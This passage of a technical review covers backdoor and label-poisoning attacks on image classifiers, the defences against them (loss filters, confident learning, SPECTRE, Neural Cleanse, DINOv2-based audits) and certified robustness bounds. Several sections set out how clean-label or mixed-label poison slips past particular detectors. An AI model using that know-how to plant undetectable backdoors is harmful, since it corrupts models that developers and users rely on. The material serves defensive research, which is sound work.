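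*Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) contains the test most relevant to label control. Three annotators checked the labels of 300 examples from the poisoned training set of each of three attacks, and the clean-label attack had the highest share of correct labels. We would expect this if people notice dirty labels, but the clean-label attack also used far fewer poisoned examples, which left fewer chances for a wrong label to appear in the sample.

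The evidence that human inspectors would catch dirty-label attacks is similarly thin. Turner and colleagues spotted mislabelled poison when they inspected suspicious pictures, but they knew what to expect because the attack was their own. None of these studies tested whether inspectors could detect tampering in a dataset with a realistic number of honest mistakes and a few planted ones. The claims that clean-label attacks pass human inspection and dirty-label attacks fail it are therefore mostly assumptions.

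## Do defences against wrong labels stop backdoors?

Tools that developers already use to find accidental labelling mistakes can also remove many of the wrong labels that a backdoor attack relies on. How well they work depends largely on whether the model checking the labels has learned from the poisoned ones. If the attacker keeps every label correct, these tools have no wrong labels to find, and the developer has to look for the trigger instead.

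### Tools made for honest mistakes

The simplest tool is a loss filter, where the developer trains a model briefly and deletes the pictures with the highest loss. Networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a mislabelled picture usually has a higher loss than a correctly labelled one.

Co-teaching trains two networks at once and filters the data throughout training. In each batch, each network selects the pictures on which its own loss is lowest and passes them to the other to train on. The networks start from different random weights and make different mistakes, so the exchange helps keep each one from reinforcing its own mistakes.

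A loss filter needs a cut-off, and a two-component loss model estimates one from the data. It assumes that the losses of correct labels follow one distribution, with density $g_0$, and the losses of wrong labels another, with density $g_1$. If a share $\pi$ of the labels is wrong, a label with loss $\ell$ is wrong with probability

$$\frac{\pi\, g_1(\ell)}{\pi\, g_1(\ell) + (1-\pi)\, g_0(\ell)}.$$

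An algorithm finds the share and the two curves that best fit the observed losses. The developer can then delete every picture whose label is more likely wrong than right.

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find errors in benchmark test sets, works with predicted probabilities. It allows for the fact that a model may be surer of some classes than others:

1. Divide the training set into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and predict the classes of the fifth, and repeat until every picture has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
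2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability of $j$ over all pictures labelled $j$.
3. For each picture, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the likely true class.
4. Count how many pictures labelled $i$ have the likely true class $j$, and rescale the counts to match the number of labels in each class.
5. For each pair of different classes, delete that many pictures, starting with those for which the probability of $j$ exceeds that of $i$ by the most.

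Suppose pictures labelled "truck" get an average truck probability of 0.9. A picture labelled "deer" with a truck probability of 0.95 passes that threshold, so the method counts it as probably a mislabelled truck.

The oldest of these ideas is to compare each picture with its nearest neighbours, the pictures whose features are most similar to its own. The disagreement score of picture $i$ is $m_i / k$, where $m_i$ is the number of its $k$ nearest neighbours that have a different label from it. A truck labelled "deer" scores 1 if all its neighbours are correctly labelled trucks.

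### The loss depends on the model

An accidentally mislabelled example usually has nothing in common with other mislabelled examples, so the network has to memorise it separately. Backdoor examples share a trigger, and once the network has learned that trigger, their wrong labels no longer produce a high loss. The table shows the size of this effect in the two-feature model of deer and trucks. It compares a model that has learned only the content with one that has also learned the backdoor well enough to give a patched truck a 98% probability of being a deer.

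| Training picture | Loss before the backdoor | Loss after the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, labelled "deer" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Truck, labelled "deer" by mistake | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| Truck with a patch, labelled "deer" | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Deer with a patch, labelled "deer" | 0.02 | 0.00001 |

A loss filter would find the patched trucks with the first model but not with the second. The accidentally mislabelled example has a high loss in both columns, though a real network might eventually memorise it. The patched deer never has a high loss, and it has the lowest loss of all once the model has learned the backdoor.

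Turner and colleagues ranked their mislabelled poison with a classifier trained only on 1,024 trusted pictures, so it corresponds to the first column. About 20 of the 100 poisoned pictures were among the 300 with the highest losses, compared with 0.6 for a random selection. The other 280 or so were clean, probably because a classifier with so little training data misclassifies many clean pictures. Deleting all 300 would leave about 80 poisoned pictures, and roughly 75 were enough for a very successful attack in the same study. The ranking is therefore more useful for alerting a person to the attack than for removing the poison automatically.

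In the model trained on the clean-label poison, by contrast, the poisoned pictures had losses as low as those of clean ones or lower, consistent with the last row of the table. Filtering out high-loss pictures with that model would delete difficult clean pictures and keep the poisoned ones. Co-teaching could make matters worse, because once both networks have learned the trigger, each will select triggered pictures for the other to train on.

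The held-out predictions in confident learning don't solve this problem either. If a fifth of the patched trucks are held out, the model still learns the patch from the other four fifths and confidently predicts "deer" for the held-out trucks.

### Looking for losses that are too low

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) turns the filter upside down and looks for pictures that the network learns suspiciously fast. In the first phase of training, the developer minimises the average of

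$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on picture $i$ and $\gamma$ is a threshold such as 0.5. If a picture's loss drops below the threshold, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Ordinary pictures therefore stay near the threshold, while pictures with a trigger can fall well below it. The developer sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss and continues training on the others. At the end, the developer trains on the isolated pictures with the gradient reversed, to make the model unlearn the connection between the trigger and the label.

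This approach doesn't depend on wrong labels, so it could in principle also work on clean-label poison. Zeng and colleagues tested it on their Narcissus attack, which adds faint noise designed to look typical of the target class. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the defence isolated 500 pictures, none of them poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time. With 250 poisoned pictures, the defence isolated three of them, about as many as a random 1% of the training set would contain, and the attack succeeded every time.

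The defence also reduced clean accuracy by unlearning hundreds of honest pictures, from 89.5% to 83.3% in the first test and from 89.4% to 75.3% in the second. Even on a training set without poison, accuracy fell by about 4 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to the low poisoning rate, at which the network doesn't fit the poisoned pictures noticeably faster than easy clean ones. The defence might still work against cruder triggers or larger amounts of poison.

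### Learning the features before the labels

Another solution is to keep the labels away from most of the network until it has learned its features. Huang and colleagues, who had found that poisoned pictures lie close to their true class when a network learns without labels, built a defence on this observation. It has four stages:

1. Train the feature layers on the pictures alone, so that two altered copies of one picture get similar features and different pictures get different ones.
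2. Freeze these layers and train only the final classifier on the labels, with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.
3. Keep the labels of the pictures with the lowest loss, for example half of the training set, and discard the other labels but not the pictures.
4. Fine-tune the whole network on the labelled and unlabelled pictures together.

This defence treats a low loss as a sign that a label is trustworthy, whereas *Anti-Backdoor Learning* treats it as a sign of poisoning. Both can make sense because they measure the loss in different models. Here, the final classifier uses frozen features learned without labels. These place a patched truck near other trucks, so the classifier has difficulty fitting the label "deer". *Anti-Backdoor Learning* trains all the network's layers on the labels, so the network can learn to detect the patch and fit the label easily.

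Separating the two steps offers less protection against correctly labelled poison. An image of a deer with a trigger matches the label "deer", so it will probably keep that label in the third stage. The fourth stage then trains all the layers on that label, which gives the network another chance to learn the trigger.

### An audit of label-only poison

FLIP plants a backdoor by flipping labels and leaves the pictures untouched, which makes it a good test for these tools because the wrong labels are the only evidence. In October 2026, Dey and Islam audited CIFAR-10 training sets containing 1,500 such flips. The developer in their scenario has no trusted labels and doesn't know the trigger, the classes involved, or whether there has been an attack.

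They ran the same neighbour test on three sets of features. The first came from a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels, a network a developer might have at hand. The second came from DINOv2, a public network trained on unlabelled pictures, with its weights frozen. The third, a control, came from a ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels, which a real developer wouldn't have.

They scored each test by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When the attacker relabelled mainly dogs as cats, the neighbour test scored 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, 0.967 on DINOv2's and 0.995 on the control's.

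The control shows that features from an ordinary labelled training run can work for this purpose. The same architecture, trained on the same pictures with correct labels, gave nearly perfect results. To fit the wrong labels, the poisoned network had moved the features of the relabelled dogs towards those of the cats, so the dogs no longer stood out.

A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), depends more on the top of the ranking, where the developer deletes pictures. Each poisoned picture in the ranking has a share of poison among the pictures up to and including it, and AUPRC is roughly the average of those shares. A random ranking would score about 0.03, because 3% of the labels were wrong. The prototype test in the table compares each picture with the average features of every class.

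| Features | Neighbours, truck to deer | Neighbours, dog to cat | Prototypes, truck to deer | Prototypes, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, smaller model | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, larger model | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The choice of test matters, particularly on DINOv2, but both tests are almost useless for the dog and cat labels when run on the poisoned features.

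Dey and Islam also tried the simplest option, a loss filter on the poisoned network. It scored an AUROC of 0.893 for truck to deer and 0.757 for dog to cat, so the flipped labels still had higher losses than most correct ones. FLIP's pictures contain no trigger, which may explain why their losses stayed high, while the losses of patched pictures fell. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* would probably isolate clean pictures here. But to catch 90% of the flips, the loss filter had to delete 14,382 clean pictures for truck to deer and 29,393 for dog to cat, which is more than half of the training set.

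Using features from a network that wasn't trained on the poison, such as DINOv2, helps only tests that compare a picture with its label. Activation clustering, an older defence, instead looks for two groups of pictures within each class. In the dog-to-cat case, its AUROC within the target class was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's, where it ranked most poison as less suspicious than clean pictures. Such a test relies on the structure that a network develops when it is trained on the poison.

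CIFAR-10 may also have been unusually easy for DINOv2, whose training data included many similar pictures. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2's features reaches 96.3% accuracy on the dataset. A public network may not group the classes nearly as well for medical scans or satellite pictures. The audit could therefore be least reliable on specialised data, where a developer depends most on outside experts for labels.

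### The cost of deleting the poison

The prototype test starts by averaging the features of all pictures with a given label. Let $f_i$ be the feature list of picture $i$, scaled to length one, $y_i$ the class on its label, and $\mu_c$ the scaled average for class $c$. The similarity of the picture to a class is $S_{ic} = \mu_c^\top f_i$, and the score is

$$\left(\max_c S_{ic}\right) - S_{i y_i}.$$

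The score measures how much better a picture fits its best-matching class than the class on its label. About 92% of the pictures score exactly zero because their labelled class is the best match. The class averages include some poisoned pictures, so Dey and Islam compute an average for each class, drop the 20% of its pictures farthest from that average, and then compute the average again.

They compared this test with SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues had recommended against FLIP. For each class, SPECTRE estimates how the clean pictures' features vary in the poisoned network, using statistics that a minority of poisoned pictures can't distort much. It then rescales the features so that clean pictures vary about equally in every direction, and deletes the pictures that still stand out.

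SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class, and the developer doesn't know which class contains the poison, so the developer has to delete the same share of every class. When Dey and Islam instead deleted the 2,728 pictures with the highest scores overall, 2,372 of them came from outside the poisoned class. They therefore deleted the highest-scoring 20% of each class and retrained the network on the rest. The figures are averages over three training runs.

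| Flipped labels | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototypes on DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototypes on DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

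Both defences stop the truck-to-deer attack. The prototype test deletes only 6% of the data and restores accuracy to within half a point of the 92.6% that the network reaches with correct labels. SPECTRE deletes much more data but lowers accuracy surprisingly little, perhaps because CIFAR-10 has thousands of pictures per class. A developer with a few dozen pictures per class might not want to give up a fifth of them.

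The difference is starker in the number of clean pictures lost. To catch 90% of the truck-to-deer flips, the prototype test deleted 69 clean pictures and SPECTRE deleted 8,555. Two older defences that search the poisoned features, spectral signatures and activation clustering, deleted 11,145 and 8,630. However, SPECTRE loses most of these clean pictures because it isn't given the target class. When Dey and Islam gave it the class for dog-to-cat flips, it caught 83% of them and deleted 1,739 clean pictures. That is roughly competitive with the prototype test, which caught 90% and deleted 2,082.

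Checking with DINOv2 is also faster. The procedure, including the final training run, took 1.08 times as long as training the network once. SPECTRE took twice as long as a single run, because the developer has to train a network on the poisoned data before searching that data.

### Better scores and safer models

The filter that detects poison best doesn't always stop the attack best after retraining. Dey and Islam ran confident learning on DINOv2's features and let it delete as many pictures as the prototype test did. For dog to cat, confident learning had the higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951, but the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after retraining, compared with 25.7% for the prototype test.

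AUROC can mislead here because clean pictures vastly outnumber poisoned ones. With an AUROC of 0.967, a poisoned picture looks, on average, less suspicious than 3.3% of the clean ones. That is 1,600 pictures, more than all the poison in the dataset. AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether the few thousand pictures that the developer deletes will be clean or poisoned.

AUPRC was better at predicting the large difference for dog to cat, where confident learning scored 0.353 and the prototype test 0.727. It failed for truck to deer, where confident learning and the neighbour test had similar AUPRCs of 0.584 and 0.614 but left attack success rates of 51.3% and 8.6%. Some smaller reversals are less convincing. A refined neighbour test detected more poison than the plain one but left attack success about 3 points higher for both pairs of classes, which could easily come from variation between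 training runs.

Such large gaps may arise because FLIP's success rate rises steeply with the number of flipped labels. In the original experiments, the attack succeeded 12.4% of the time with 150 flips and 54.9% with 300. A filter that catches 90% of 1,500 flips leaves 150, and one that catches 80% leaves 300. The leftover flips aren't the same ones that FLIP would choose for a small attack, so the success rates won't match exactly, but a modest difference in detection could determine whether the backdoor survives.

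The prototype test cut the attack's success rate on the three harder pairs of classes from between 94% and 99% to 24.3% for dog to cat, 24.4% for cat to dog and 24.6% for car to truck. Ordinary misclassification probably accounts for about 6 percentage points of the dog-to-cat figure.

Dey and Islam tried to predict which pairs would be hard. For each ordered pair of classes, they counted the pictures in the first class that had at least half of their nearest neighbours in the second. These pictures could be given the second class's label without differing from most of their neighbours. There were 265 for dog to cat, 82 for cat to dog, 72 for car to truck and none for truck to deer. The attack survived only where the count was above zero, but the size of the count made no difference to the final success rate. They trained networks for only one of the 29 pairs with a count of zero, so this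 rule needs more testing. The count also requires correct labels, which the developer in their scenario doesn't have.

Deleting more of the poison didn't always help either. In a test with label flips chosen to be harder to detect, one filter caught 45% of them and another caught 28%. The attack then succeeded 22.2% of the time with the first filter and 24.2% with the second, too small a difference for three training runs to confirm. Dey and Islam conclude that the benefit of deletion levels off, and they suggest correcting suspicious labels or giving them less weight instead. This is thin evidence for a general limit, because both filters missed more than half of the poison. An attacker who knows which defence the developer uses can weaken it.

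### When every label is correct

A clean-label attacker loses the direct influence of a wrong label on training, but also leaves no wrong labels for these checks to find. The checks might still catch some correctly labelled poison. In feature collision, the altered deer has the features of a truck, so its neighbours may be trucks. Researchers designed one version of the neighbour test to catch this kind of poison. Narcissus is harder to catch because its trigger makes a picture look even more typical of its label.

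Developers can look for the trigger in the pictures themselves. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that responds to fine, sharp detail, which is more common in artificial noise than in ordinary photographs. It caught every picture with the standard Narcissus trigger. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, the detector's overall accuracy of 98.3% implies false alarms on about 3.3% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10, removing 25 poisoned pictures would then also remove roughly 1,650 clean ones, which is an acceptable loss.

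With a smoothed trigger, the detector caught only 59% of the triggered pictures. The attack still succeeded 90% of the time, but with 400 poisoned pictures instead of 25. The researchers measured detection and attack success separately, so it isn't clear how well the attack would do after the detector removed more than half of those 400. Even an incomplete filter could force the attacker to supply many more pictures.

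The developer can also search the finished model for a backdoor. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a widely used detector, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. It flags a class if the pattern is unusually small. Neural Cleanse found nothing in a model with the Narcissus backdoor. Zeng and colleagues explain that the method looks for a small, localised trigger, while theirs covers the whole picture.

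Attempts to repair the model did little better. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures and then retrains the model, lowered the attack's success rate from 97.1% to 90.8% at best. A newer method, I-BAU, repeatedly constructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. This weakened the backdoor more, but the results were erratic even after 100 rounds. Some of the triggers it constructed began to resemble real features of the classes, and unlearning those reduced clean accuracy. This may be because the attack's trigger was designed to look typical of a class, which makes it hard to unlearn without also unlearning the class's real features.

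### Can a detector find the target class?

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, look for the backdoor in the model's weights. They add a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, and train it towards one class at a time while the original weights $W$ stay fixed. If $\Delta W$ is the change that the adapter makes, they measure

$$E = \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|} \quad\text{and}\quad C = \frac{\langle W, \Delta W\rangle}{\|W\|\,\|\Delta W\|}.$$

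The first number measures the relative size of the change, and the second measures how well the change aligns with the existing weights. A backdoor has already given the model a shortcut to the target class, so adapting to that class should take a small, well-aligned change.

Across four datasets and three dirty-label triggers, the method ranked the true target class first in 86.7% of the poisoned models. But the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data, far more than most attacks need. When only 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, even the method's shortlist of suspected classes contained the target class only 42% of the time.

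Narcissus was the hardest case. The method ranked the right class first on only one of four CIFAR-10 networks. MM-BD, a detector that looks for classes with unusually high confidence, also succeeded on one of the four. Neural Cleanse failed on both networks it was tested on, and a third detector, K-Arm, failed on all four. Arazzi and Nocera tried three other ways to find the class, but chance patterns in clean models were at least as strong as the backdoor's signal.

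Knowing the target class made it possible to repair the model. Training an adapter to resist a reconstructed trigger cut the attack's success from about 100% to between 0.2% and 8.7% on three convolutional networks, but lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 5 points. On a vision transformer, it removed the backdoor completely but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. Treating all ten classes as possible targets worked much worse. It lowered one network's accuracy by 22 points. On another, it lowered accuracy by 13 points and did not weaken the backdoor.

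They therefore draw up a shortlist of classes, repair the model for each one and keep the repair that makes the attack fail. The right class was on the shortlist for three of the four networks. But checking whether the attack has failed appears to require the trigger, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have, so finding the right class remains that auditor's main obstacle.

Results on other clean-label attacks are more encouraging. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) modifies MM-BD, a detector that searches for the input giving one class the largest possible lead over the others. A class with distinctive features can have a large lead even without a backdoor. The modified version therefore learns each class's normal features from ten clean pictures of it, and penalises the search for relying on them.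 A large lead that remains is more likely to come from a trigger.

A detection counted as correct only if the method also named the target class. On CIFAR-10, the modified detector identified 56% of Narcissus backdoors, up from 16% for the original. For a clean-label attack that adds an artificial reflection to the picture, the rate rose from 76% to 94%. Both versions found every backdoor from an attack that adds a sinusoidal wave. Correct labels alone therefore don't hide a backdoor from a detector that inspects the model. Narcissus seems to be hard to detect because its trigger resembles the target class, although the attacks also used different amounts of poison.

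### Mixing correct and wrong labels

An attacker who controls labels can combine wrong labels with correct ones. Yang, Miller and Kesidis describe a mixed attack that adds the trigger to pictures from one source class and labels them as the target class, as in an ordinary dirty-label attack, but also adds it to pictures from other classes and leaves their labels correct. If the source is trucks and the target is deer, trucks with the trigger are labelled "deer" and frogs with the trigger are labelled "frog". The model learns to classify trucks with the trigger as deer, while the trigger doesn't change how it classifies other classes.

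The attacker adds the correct labels mainly to avoid redirecting pictures from the wrong classes. These labels also make the backdoor harder to find. The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a small patch and 50 mislabelled pictures. The last column is the detection rate of the modified MM-BD.

| Correctly labelled pictures with the patch | Attack success on the source class | Other classes redirected | Backdoors detected |
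|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 54% | 96% |
| 25 | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 25% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 12% | 62% |
| 150 | 89% | 12% | 46% |

Adding as many correctly labelled pictures as mislabelled ones lowered detection by 26 points without reducing the attack's success. Detection fell less for other triggers, from 78% to 66% for a faint chessboard, from 84% to 78% for a blended patch and from 100% to 94% for a single altered pixel.

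The likely reason is that the patch alone no longer predicts the target class. The network has to combine it with features of the source class, so the patch contributes less to the extreme confidence that the detector searches for. A real network can learn this combination and keep the backdoor. The two-feature model can't, so there the correctly labelled pictures would only cancel some of the wrong labels' effect.

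These detectors examine only the finished model. A developer who still has the training data could search it for the 50 wrong labels. If the check used features learned without those labels, the correctly labelled pictures wouldn't hide the wrong ones. The mixed attack therefore mainly threatens people who receive a model without its data.

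## What can be proved about attackers with and without label control?

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that the model's prediction for a particular input would stay the same however an attacker corrupted up to $r$ training examples. Researchers have derived certificates for attackers who can change anything in the training data and for attackers who can change only labels. Comparing the two shows how much a developer gains from knowing that nobody has touched the inputs. For attackers who must keep every label correct, the main results come from learning theory.

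### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how many models a single training example can affect:

1. Give each example a hash, a number that depends only on that example, such as the sum of its pixel values. Use the hash to assign the example to one of $k$ parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the $k$ models vote on each test picture, and break ties by a fixed order of the classes.

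Adding or removing one example changes one part and therefore at most one vote. If $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the result is safe against

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ gives an extra vote to any class that would win a tie. The division by two is there because a corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

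Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "deer", 11 vote "truck", and "deer" wins ties. If nine votes switch from "deer" to "truck", "deer" still leads 21 to 20, but if ten switch, it loses 20 to 21. This matches the formula, which gives $\lfloor 19/2 \rfloor = 9$. Altering a picture counts as removing it and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers nine added pictures but only four altered ones.

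The proof assumes nothing about the attacker's method or where the data come from. It requires that training on the same part always produces the same model, so the developer has to fix the random seeds. The developer can compute $r$ from data that may already contain poison. If the attacker made at most $r$ changes, the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

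No certificate of this kind can exceed $k/2$, and raising that limit requires more parts. More parts leave less data for each model, which lowers accuracy. The vote classified 70% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly with 50 parts, but only 45% with 1,000.

### How much trusted inputs help

If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the inputs. In the label-flip version of their method, Levine and Feizi train a shared feature network on all the images without using the labels. Each of the $k$ models then learns from the labels in its own part of the training set. The method assigns each image to a part using only its pixels, so a flipped label still affects only one vote.

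The next table gives the largest attack at which the vote was correct and certified for half of the test pictures, with the best number of parts in each case. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Additions or removals | Equivalent in altered pictures | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 509 | 254 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 4 | 392 |
| GTSRB | 20 | 10 | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, a developer who can trust the inputs can tolerate almost a hundred times as many corrupted examples. Most of this gain comes from the shared features. With 50 parts, the median certificate was 9 additions or removals in the general version and 25 flips in the label-flip version, the most that 50 parts allow. But the label-flip version could use 1,000 parts and still classify 89% of pictures correctly. The features matter less on MNIST, where a model can learn the digits from very few examples.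 A developer with a trustworthy network trained on other data could use its features in the general version too, which would probably narrow the gap.

Trusting the labels doesn't help in the way that trusting the pictures does. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates the method in terms of objects known to be clean, which every model may use, and objects that may be poisoned, which the developer has to divide among the models. Every model could use the clean labels, but a network learns almost nothing from labels without pictures, whereas it can learn useful features from unlabeled pictures. The general certificate therefore covers the same number of corruptions whether or not the attacker controls the labels. Levine and Feizi mention another group's certificate for clean-label attacks. On 13,007 MNIST digits, the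 largest distortion it covered was equivalent to two pixels across the whole training set.

Splitting also requires plenty of labels. Gosch and colleagues give the example of a seven-class citation network, where splitting into 281 parts would leave each model about four labels. They make up the shortfall by having each model generate extra labels from its own part. The proof remains valid because no information passes between parts.

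### Certificates from random flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider what would happen if the developer flipped each training label with probability $q$ and retrained many times. In a task with two classes, let $p$ be the share of those models that give the majority answer. An attacker can't change that answer with $r$ flips as long as

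$$r \le \frac{\log\left(4p(1-p)\right)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

If 99% of the models agree, the formula certifies 19 flips at $q = 0.4$ but none at $q = 0.1$. Heavier random noise reduces the effect of a few deliberate flips but makes 99% agreement harder to reach. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier on fixed features, which lets them bound $p$ by calculation instead of retraining. When distinguishing dogs from fish, their classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 175 flips, less than half of what Levine and Feizi achieved.

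Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe their method as a defence against clean-label attacks, reasoning that altering a picture until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to changing the label. But their proof holds the features fixed, and an altered picture can have features that no relabelled picture has, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to clean-label attacks.

### Exact certificates

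The certificates so far are lower bounds on the number of flips an attacker needs, and the true number may be much higher. An exact certificate gives the true number. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) derived the first one for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*. They use the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained with a particular loss, behaves like a support vector machine, so they can write the attacker's choice of flips and the resulting training run as a single optimisation problem.

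Solving that problem can take exponential time, so the experiments use only 10 or 20 labels per class. On a two-class citation network with 20 labels, flipping one label reduced certified accuracy to 79% for the most robust model and to 23% for a model that did not use the links between papers.

They also certify whole test sets at once. Most certificates let the attacker choose a different set of label flips for every test input, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. With a fifth of the labels flipped, no prediction on this network could be certified individually, but any single attack was certain to leave more than 40% of the predictions unchanged.

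Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. If the developer regularises the model strongly enough, every training example gets the same weight, and a two-class prediction for test input $t$ is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\, Q_{ti},$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $Q_{ti}$ measures the similarity between $t$ and training input $i$. A flip reverses one term, so the attacker's best strategy is to flip the largest terms that support the current answer. If the terms are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, they add up to 7. Flipping the 3 leaves 1, and flipping a 2 as well leaves −3, so the exact certificate is one flip.

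With this method, a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, 2% of the labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's vote can't certify anything beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved the vote by calculating how many flips it takes to change each model's vote, where the original proof assumes one. With this change and another type of model, 10 parts gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts.

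These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The output of a network of width $w$ can differ from the infinite-width output by an amount that shrinks roughly as $\ln w / \sqrt{w}$. The CIFAR-10 model was also very simple, with one hidden layer, without a non-linear activation, applied to features learned without labels.

### Comparing certificates with attack budgets

On CIFAR-10, the general certificate covers up to four altered training pictures for the median test picture. That is enough for the chessboard attack with one poisoned picture, but not for the stronger version with 20 or the classic patch attack, which uses roughly 75 mislabelled pictures.

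Label-flip certificates come closer to the size of real attacks. The median of 392 is well below the 1,000 flips that FLIP used for its striped trigger, but well above the 50 or so in the natural-style attack by Xu and colleagues. The comparison is only approximate, because the medians describe ordinary test pictures and a trigger could make the vote closer before any poisoning. An attack larger than the certificate may also fail, since the certificate is only a minimum. The gap between 4 and 392 therefore reflects what developers can currently prove, which may differ greatly from the relative strength of actual attacks.

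### How much error can noise force?

Learning theory deals with overall accuracy rather than single predictions. In the standard model, the learner knows a family of rules that contains a correct one, and the goal is to find what error the learner can guarantee for any distribution of inputs.

Random label noise is the mildest case. If each label flips independently with probability $\eta$ below one half, many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy with enough data, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains. At one half, every label is uniformly random, so learning is impossible, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* notes.

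A deliberate attacker is much worse, because extra data no longer helps. Under malicious noise, which Kearns and Li studied in 1993, the attacker gets to replace each example with probability $\eta$ and chooses both its input and its label. Under nasty noise, the attacker also chooses which examples to replace. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee and shows that learners do better if they can randomize their predictions.

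| Noise | What the attacker controls | Error with fixed answers | Error with random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial label noise | Labels of chosen examples | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Malicious | Inputs and labels of randomly selected examples | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ |
| Nasty | Inputs and labels of chosen examples | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac{3}{2}\,\eta$ |

A simple example shows where these limits come from. Suppose one kind of picture makes up a share $d$ of the data, and nothing else in the data reveals its label. An attacker who flips half of its labels, so that $\eta = d/2$, leaves it labeled "deer" and "truck" equally often. A learner that always gives the same answer may be wrong on the whole share $d = 2\eta$, while one that tosses a coin is wrong on half of it. Under malicious noise, the attacker can't choose which examples to replace, so correct examples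 of this picture still arrive at the rate $(1-\eta)d$. Matching them with an equal number of false ones requires $\eta = (1-\eta)d$, which gives $d = \eta/(1-\eta)$.

With $\eta = 10\%$ and fixed answers, adversarial label noise forces an error of 20% and malicious noise only 11%, even though the malicious attacker can also write inputs. The label attacker does more damage because it can choose which examples to corrupt. A nasty-noise attacker can choose them too, so comparing it with the label attacker isolates the effect of controlling inputs. That control adds nothing against fixed answers and raises the error by half against random ones.

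That ordering has little bearing on backdoors, whose designers try to keep the overall error low. With 20 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, $\eta$ is 0.04%, so even $2\eta$ is only 0.08%. Pictures with the trigger are so rare in ordinary data that a model could misclassify all of them without exceeding any of these limits.

### Learning from correctly labelled poison

In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) measure the share of test inputs on which an attacker could cause an error. Their attacker knows the correct rule, the training set and the test input, and can add any number of correctly labelled examples but can't remove or change existing ones. They assume the correct rule belongs to the learner's family of rules.

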